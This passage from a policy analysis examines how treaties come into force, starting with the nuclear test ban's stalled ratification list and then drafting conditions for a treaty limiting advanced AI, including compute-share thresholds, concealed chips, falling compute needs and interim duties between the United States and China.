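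The first Article XIV conference met in Vienna in October 1999, and 92 states adopted a declaration there, according to *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*, a record by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Later conferences have mostly been held every two years. The 2003 conference went further than the earlier ones by adopting twelve practical measures, such as regional seminars and legal help for governments preparing to ratify. The participating states could not agree to appoint a special representative or set up a fund for the work.

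Much of the follow-up consists of diplomats raising the subject. In a 2014 United Nations report, France lists contacts with states that had not ratified, and Hungary and Guatemala list similar efforts.

When the 2003 conference met, twelve required states had not ratified. Four of them have since ratified: Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Indonesia and Vietnam. The seminars and legal help may have contributed, though nobody has shown that they did. None of the four has nuclear weapons, and the conferences have had no visible effect on the nuclear-armed states.

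The fourteenth conference met in September 2025. The CTBTO reported that the conference adopted its declaration by acclamation and that Papua New Guinea had ratified since the previous conference in 2023. In the draft declaration (CTBTO, 2025), governments regretted the lack of "tangible progress" among the nuclear-armed states that had not ratified. Russia had attended all the earlier conferences but refused to attend this one, according to its *Foreign Ministry statement on the reasons for Russia's refusal to participate* (2025).

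Johnson thinks the states that have ratified waste the little leverage these meetings give them. Signatories may attend, but only states that have ratified can vote. Yet in 2003 those states let Israel, which had signed but not ratified, keep a direct mention of the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of the declaration. If signatories can shape decisions without ratifying, the right to vote gives them no reason to ratify.

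### Proposals to start the test ban among willing states

Several people have proposed ways around the list.

In 2003 Johnson proposed a short protocol under which states would provisionally apply the whole treaty except its entry-into-force condition. It would cover every state that had ratified, unless the state opted out in writing. Governments that had signed but not ratified could opt in by notifying the depositary, which might help a president whose parliament was blocking ratification. Johnson later argued in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that this would not remove the incentive for others to ratify, because the arrangement would be temporary.

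Koplow proposes a second treaty, modelled on the 1994 seabed agreement, that would repeat the test ban's contents and add a waiver like Tlatelolco's. Each state would choose whether the ban applied to it immediately, after one year or only once all 44 required states had ratified, and could later change its choice. The ban would start a year after twenty states had accepted it. The one-year option would let a government see who else was joining. The United States, for example, could wait for Russia and China without waiting for North Korea.

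Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, considers whether the states that have ratified could declare the treaty in force among themselves. Carlson reasons that these states hold the right to insist on all 44 ratifications, so they can give it up together. Carlson writes that if they then set up the treaty's institutions and act as its members, "the law will follow the facts". But Carlson would require every state that has ratified to agree, and considers the plan unrealistic.

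These proposals face several legal objections:

- **Who can agree to it.** Johnson believes that any group of states that have ratified could arrange provisional application. Carlson says the "negotiating States" that must agree to it usually include every state that took part in adopting the treaty, which here means the UN General Assembly, and suggests an Assembly resolution. It is unclear whether a majority vote there could stand in for India's consent.
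- **What the negotiators intended.** They considered a waiver in 1996 and rejected it. Carlson replies that states may interpret Article XIV differently today, but it is hard to find in the text a power that its authors deliberately left out.
- **What parliaments approved.** Many agreed to a ban that would apply only when all 44 states had joined. Some governments would need a new vote before accepting it on other terms.
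- **Two classes of member.** Some states would have full obligations while others merely helped to run the monitoring system. They would have to agree on who pays for inspections and what happens to stations in countries that have not ratified.

The last objection is the easiest to answer, because the law of the sea has worked for decades even though its members accepted different texts. Consent is a harder problem for Johnson's and Carlson's plans than for Koplow's, since his new treaty would bind only the states that join it. A state that ratified the original would lose its power to keep the others waiting, but Koplow argues that it has no right to that power.

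The political objections are stronger. Carlson finds it hard to imagine going ahead without the United States and its contributions. Republicans in Congress could also object, as they did to the Security Council's 2016 resolution. A campaign that attracted only forty or fifty states would make support for the ban look weaker than it is. Critics add that an early start would relieve the pressure on India, Pakistan and North Korea to join. Johnson answers that American opposition has already done so.

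Johnson also rejects extending the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests to underground ones. Amending that treaty requires the consent of the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, so this approach would leave the main obstacle in place.

Because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it can no longer block a consensus among the states that have ratified. But a ban among willing states would now include only two nuclear-armed countries, the United Kingdom and France. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) raised the possibility of starting the treaty provisionally if the United States and China had joined Russia, Britain and France.

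These plans would be most useful in that situation. Carlson reports general agreement that North Korea should not be able to hold up the treaty alone, but no agreement on how to prevent it. Governments could settle the method now and use it only if the five recognised nuclear powers ratify. The decision would be easier before anyone knows which state will be the last holdout.

### Whether a way out weakens the incentive to join

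A lower minimum tempts states to leave ratification to others. An escape clause creates the same temptation, except that a state holding out must wait for the clause to apply. The ten-state example shows how long that wait has to be to remove the temptation. Suppose all ten states must ratify at first, but nine are enough after D years. Suppose also that payoffs are annual and the other nine states ratify at once.

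A state that joins immediately nets 6 a year. If it holds out, it gets nothing for D years and then 9 a year as the only outsider. Over T years, holding out is better when

9(T − D) > 6T, which is the same as D < T/3.

A government that looks fifteen years ahead would therefore hold out if the delay were shorter than five years, while one that looks only six years ahead would hold out only if it were shorter than two. A long delay preserves the incentive to join, but it harms the other nine states if the tenth never intended to ratify. With a five-year delay, each of the nine loses 25 while waiting. They would still do better than under a condition with no way out, which would leave them with nothing.

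The example assumes that only one state holds out and that this state wants the treaty. If two held out, the treaty would still be stuck after the delay. An escape clause gives up no leverage over a government that would rather have no treaty at all, as is probably true of several states missing from the test ban.

Real treaties offer little evidence of how often escape clauses encourage states to hold out. Brazil benefited from its neighbours' restraint under the Treaty of Tlatelolco for decades without accepting the same limits. But a strict condition would have let Brazil block the treaty, and there is no sign that this would have made it join sooner. Koplow notes that China, France, North Korea, Vietnam and the Democratic Republic of the Congo never joined the 1963 test ban. If that treaty had required the same 44 states as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it would still not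 be in force.

### Choosing an escape clause

| Clause | Real precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each state may waive the condition for itself | Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | In force for most of the region within eight years |
| States that have ratified meet and decide | Cocoa agreement, 2001 | Provisionally in force in October 2003 |
| A lower threshold applies after a set date | Timber agreement, 2006 | Not met in time; in force only in December 2011 |
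| A lower threshold applies after a set date | Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2016 | Never in force |

A date ends a deadlock only if the treaty also specifies what happens then. The simplest such clause would bring the treaty into force on that date for the states that had ratified it, but none of the treaties discussed here has one. The test-ban chairman's rejected plan of June 1996 combined a date with a lower number of ratifications.

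A lower second threshold applies automatically, so no government has to win a vote to use it, but it may still depend on the same states. The Trans-Pacific Partnership's second threshold was 85 per cent of the group's output. It would have had to be about 40 per cent to work without the United States, and about 22 per cent to work without Japan as well. The drafters should have tested the second threshold as carefully as the first.

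A vote is more flexible because governments can consider which states are missing and why before they decide, which is useful when nobody can predict which state will refuse. But if the decision needs consensus, any state that has ratified can prolong the deadlock, perhaps on behalf of an ally that has not. A two-thirds majority avoids this but could bind a state to the treaty while its rival stays out, so outvoted states need a right to postpone their obligations.

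For arms control, the safest combination is probably to have the treaty wait for the required states until a set date, then let each ratifying state waive the requirement for itself. The initial wait gives states a reason to ratify together. After that date, states that can accept a rival's absence may begin applying the treaty without obliging the others to do so.

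## Writing the condition for a treaty on advanced AI

The United States and China would be the obvious states to require for a treaty limiting advanced AI, because their companies build most of the leading systems. There would also be less time to wait for them to ratify than there was with the test ban or the climate treaties, because AI could advance beyond what the text covers during an ordinary ratification process.

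No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become. Governments have agreed a binding convention on AI and human rights, and researchers have drafted stricter texts. Of the two main drafts, one covers entry into force in a single sentence and the other does not address it.

### What existing texts require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the condition for entry into force as five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. Once that condition is met, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month.

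No government can block entry into force alone, since 44 of the 46 members would have to stay out to keep their ratifications below three. Progress has still been slow. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to a second Council of Europe notice (2026). At about that time, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date of entry into force for the EU. Even with a fifth ratification that June, the convention could not have entered into force before October, more than two years after it opened for signature.

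This delay does limited harm, because a government acting alone can protect its citizens from discriminatory software. A limit on the power of AI systems depends much more on what rivals do.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Article XIII would bring the treaty into force 60 days after the second ratification. Any state may ratify, so any two states, such as Tuvalu and Nauru, could be enough.

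The draft bans possessing and using such systems as well as building them. Two small states would lose nothing by promising not to build them, but developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Members would have to do without these models while everyone else kept using them. The nuclear weapons ban could start early because its members had little to give up, but here even countries with no AI industry would lose more than that. A country with an AI industry would take a larger risk by joining, because it could not know which other states the treaty would bind.

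In return, an early start would give members a hotline, yearly conferences to revise the limit, and a duty to negotiate an inspection agency. They could get most of these without accepting the ban first.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Their own draft also sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations and adds inspections, controls on chips and restrictions on research. None of its fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force.

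Several deadlines nevertheless run from the day the agreement enters into force. Members then have 120 days to register their large groups of chips and move them into declared sites, and a review conference follows after three years. The omission may reflect the draft's purpose, since Scher and colleagues offer it as an illustration and leave many details to negotiators.

If governments adopted the text as it stands and agreed nothing else, the default rule would require every negotiating state to consent before the treaty entered into force. That would suit a text negotiated by the United States and China alone, but if a hundred states took part, any one of them could block it.

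The draft's institutions also depend on the two countries. The two are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and council members pay the regular budget. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations. If a drafter added a condition of twenty ratifications and neither country joined, the treaty would be in force with no council, no budget and no lawful way to approve training runs above that threshold.

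*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends less on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They hold five of the fifteen seats on the treaty's council, which takes most decisions by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so on paper the ten elected members could meet even if all five permanent members stayed away.

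Other proposals concern later stages. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of safety institutes could halt development if the risks became unacceptable. "Conditional" refers to when a pause begins, not to when the treaty binds its members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO have already signed an agreement, and asks when they should relax it.

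### A share of the world's computing power

A drafter who did not want to name the United States and China could require that members together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose the United States has 75 per cent, China 15 and all other states together 10. These figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covered only part of the world's machines, and the shares may have changed since.

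| Threshold | Can it start without China? | Can it start without the United States? | Are the two enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80% | Yes, if others with 5 points join | No | Yes |
| 88% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% | No | No | No, others with 5 points must join |

At 55 per cent, the figure in the Paris Agreement, the United States would meet the share requirement alone. The threshold would have to be above 85 per cent to require both the United States and China, because all states other than China hold 85 per cent. It could be no higher than 90 per cent, the two countries' combined share, if they are to be able to bring the treaty into force together.

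More generally, let C be China's share and R the combined share of all states other than China and the United States. The threshold T must satisfy

100 − C < T ≤ 100 − R.

This is possible only if C is greater than R, meaning that China has more computing power than all those other states combined. If the United States had 80 percent, China 8 percent and the other states 12 percent, the threshold would have to be above 92 percent and no higher than 88 percent, which is impossible. A threshold of 90 percent would let the treaty start without China and prevent the United States and China from starting it by themselves.

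With the original shares, the formula works only while China stays ahead of the rest of the world outside the United States. New data centres in the Gulf, Europe or India could end China's lead within a few years, and the formula would then fail unless the treaty had fixed the figures at signature.

A better formula would apply a threshold to each state separately, for example by requiring ratification from every state with more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. With either set of shares, this would cover only the United States and China, provided that no other state is above 5 per cent. This is almost the same as naming them, except that a third country that passed 5 per cent before the figures were fixed would also get a veto.

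### Hidden, rented and foreign-owned chips

Emissions and shipping tonnage are fairly public, but governments and companies have reasons to conceal chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought into China between 100,000 and a million H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. Uncertainty that large could matter a great deal to a formula that works only within a five-point range.

A state could also hide chips before the count so that the treaty no longer required its ratification. A government that wanted its rivals to stop while it carried on would have a motive to do this. Suppose the threshold is 88 per cent and China declares only 9 of its 15 points. The declared world total falls to 94, of which the United States and the other states hold 85, or 90.4 per cent. The treaty could then enter into force without China.

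Inspectors could not check the count either, because Scher and colleagues' draft sets up the chip registers only after entry into force. In the meantime, they think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 or more H100s or their equivalent from the buildings and their electricity use, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 chips would be very difficult. A share condition could therefore count only the large sites, and a state that spread its chips among small ones would appear to have fewer chips than it did.

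Even an honest count depends on which country each chip is counted under. An American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company. In the table below, American companies own 6 of the 10 points located in other countries, and Chinese companies rent 4 of the 10.

| Chips count for the country of | United States | China | Others | Thresholds that make both required and sufficient |
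|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site | 75 | 15 | 10 | Above 85, up to 90 |
| The owner | 81 | 15 | 4 | Above 85, up to 96 |
| The user | 75 | 19 | 6 | Above 81, up to 94 |

A threshold of 88 works under all three rules, while 92 works only if chips count for their owner's or user's country. Counting chips by site fits the obligations best, because only the host government can let inspectors in. It would also let companies change a country's weight by building abroad, much as shipowners can by changing registers.

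None of these measures gives much weight to countries that make chips but operate few of them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. A treaty that tracked new chips would need both companies to cooperate.

Taiwan is the harder case, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would reject a clause that treated it as one. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material. Negotiators should settle that arrangement alongside the treaty and keep it out of the entry-into-force condition, where it could delay the whole treaty.

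### Naming the two countries, measuring them or starting with them

Naming the United States and China avoids the problems of counting and is unlikely to offend either government, since both could present it as recognition of their lead. They could deposit their ratifications on the same day, as they did for the Paris Agreement.

A list of two is also much less fragile than a list of 44. If each government had an even chance of ratifying, the treaty's chance of entering into force would be one in four if they decided independently, and one in two if each was sure to follow the other. These are still poor odds, and other governments may ask to be on the list for prestige. Adding them would lower the odds further.

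A share condition makes most sense if computing power is spread among several countries. If five states each held a fifth, a threshold of 60 per cent would let any three start the treaty, and no single state could block it. Nobody would have to guess which of the five would refuse. But when one country holds about three quarters of the total, a share condition either effectively requires both that country and China to join or lets the treaty start without China.

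The two governments could also make an agreement between themselves and then open it to others. Scher and colleagues describe one such path, which they call hypothetical. The two heads of state would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their governments would then exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and warn each other of large training runs. A formal international agreement would follow only after they had tested inspection methods and led negotiations on limits.

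Having the treaty take effect once two particular countries ratify it is probably the fastest route, because no third country can delay the start. It also suits AI, since those two would have to work out most of the verification between themselves anyway. But other countries would be joining under rules they had no part in writing. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the two would also keep a veto over almost everything the treaty's institutions did.

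Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries could get nearly every other country to join, because members could buy AI chips and non-members normally could not. That may be too hopeful, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and India, Israel and Pakistan still never joined.

The two would not have long to persuade the others. Scher and colleagues think that if the two stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a reason to start with the two and recruit hard afterwards rather than make the start depend on a third country, since two years of restraint are worth having even if some states refuse to join.

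A bilateral core differs little in law from a worldwide treaty whose entry-into-force condition names the same two states, because both can begin with only those two as members. The main difference is who negotiates the text. Including other governments from the start takes longer but gives them a stake in the result.

### Starting without one of them

A limit on training would achieve little if either the United States or China stayed outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. On either estimate, the United States would lose its lead within a year and still face whatever risks Chinese systems created. If China joined without the United States, the leading developers could continue.

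The best argument for going ahead anyway is that members could use trade restrictions to press other states to join. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Similar trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol. However, restrictions on chip sales would put the least pressure on China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China already faces American export controls and is developing its own chip industry. The United States is home to Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and its allies are unlikely to cut it off. The restrictions would work better on a country such as Saudi Arabia, which wants large data centres and depends on imported chips.

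Some duties are also worth accepting whoever else joins. A government can protect employees who report dangerous AI projects, or practise shutting down a training run in an emergency, without giving a rival any advantage. A treaty could put these duties in a separate part that takes effect after only a few ratifications, while the limit on training would wait until the United States and China ratify.

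Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft should certainly not take effect until both have joined. As a last resort, it allows a member to take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, against anyone, including a non-member, if there is good evidence that they are building superintelligence. Members agree not to treat such actions as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it. If the treaty were in force without China, other members might believe they had permission to attack a nuclear-armed country that had never accepted the rule.

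### What a long wait would do to the limits

A limit on computing power weakens as developers learn to get the same result from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. The table applies this rate to the time three earlier treaties took from adoption to entry into force.

The last column is for a group of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the time of adoption, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

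| Length of wait | Treaty that took this long | Fall in computation needed | Time for 16 chips to get the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | Paris Agreement | 2.7 times | 9 months |
| 31 months | High seas agreement | 17 times | 6 weeks |
| 7 years and 2 months | Kyoto Protocol | About 2,700 times | 7 hours |

The last row extrapolates the trend a long way. Progress could slow, or it could speed up, since AI systems can help find better methods. Even the wait in the middle row, which is as long as the high seas agreement's, would be serious for the inspectors, because a group of chips too small to monitor could then do in six weeks what the draft had assumed would take two years.

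The text therefore needs a way to lower the limit during the wait. Scher and colleagues let their technical body revise the limits, but that body would not exist before entry into force. The treaty could instead divide the limit by three for each year after signature. After 31 months, the limit would be about 6 × 10²² operations. Once the technical body began work, it could correct the figure if progress had been faster or slower than expected.

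The date of entry into force also affects what developers do beforehand. The draft exempts models trained before that date from the ban, though developers may not train them much further. A company that expects the treaty has a reason to finish its largest training runs first, and a longer wait gives it time to finish more. Setting the cut-off at the date of signature would remove much of this incentive, although the rule would become binding only later.

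The waiting period after the last ratification should be short as well. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a data centre for leading AI systems took around four months. A waiting period of 120 days, as in the high seas agreement, would be long enough to build another one. The Paris Agreement's thirty days would be safer, and governments can prepare their domestic laws before the last ratification.

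### What could start at signature

General treaty law would do little to restrain AI developers before the treaty enters into force, so the treaty has to specify which duties begin at once. The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union and their 1988 agreement to announce missile launches are useful precedents, because both took effect on signature.

Several of the early steps that Scher and colleagues propose could work in the same way:

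- an emergency channel, with a written list of the incidents that each side must report
- advance notice of training runs above an agreed size
- a declaration of each country's large data centres and their capacity
- the preservation of chip sales records, so that inspectors can later trace where the chips went

None of these would require foreign inspectors, and the declarations would give negotiators better figures on computing power. Governments could also save time later by training inspectors and preparing secure sites for chips from smaller data centres.

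A temporary freeze on larger training runs would do more, but states would have to accept the main obligation before anyone could verify compliance. One way to limit the risk is to let the freeze lapse every 90 days unless both sides renew it. With a lead of about seven months, the United States could then reconsider before losing half its lead, provided it noticed any cheating in time.

The United States and China have agreed on a small part of this. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a White House fact sheet issued after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026. The two governments will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, when Asia-Pacific leaders meet in Shenzhen. They will also create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary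 Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the Trump-Xi summit.

It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. None of the outcomes Berkowitz reports limits training, counts chips, allows inspections or commits the two governments to negotiate a treaty. In the sequence Scher and colleagues describe, this would be an early step in building confidence. An agreed list of incidents would be a modest next step, but advance notice of large training runs would be more valuable.

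The White House also said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover every chatbot, so treaty drafters will need more precise language. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### A condition in several parts

A single date for the whole treaty would make the easiest duties wait for the hardest. The drafter could give each group of duties its own condition:

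1. The incident channel, the notices of training runs and the duty to keep records apply from signature.

2. Protections for whistleblowers and plans for emergencies enter into force after five ratifications from any states.

3. The limit on training, the inspections and any powers of enforcement enter into force thirty days after both the United States and China have ratified. No other ratification is necessary.

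4. If either country has not ratified within eighteen months, the signatories meet to revise the limits and decide whether to continue the interim duties.

The fourth part is weaker than the waivers in some other treaties. A right to waive the condition would help little here, because neither country is likely to limit its own training if the other does not. A meeting at least prevents the governments from ratifying outdated figures.

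The treaty also needs a rule for a third country that comes close to catching up with the leaders after the limit has taken effect. The entry-into-force condition cannot deal with this, because it applies only once. Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years, so a review eighteen months after the start would come before then. At that review, the two countries could offer the newcomer better terms, increase the pressure on it or relax the limit together.

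The rules for leaving will influence whether the two countries join. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If the United States holds three quarters of the world's AI computing power, it would be promising to give up all of that before withdrawing, which few senators would find easy to accept.

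Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as an outsider might need to build a competing data centre. That would make ratification easier but would also let a member leave and resume large training runs within a few months. A compromise would require the longer notice only after the first two or three years, once both governments have had time to see whether the inspections work.
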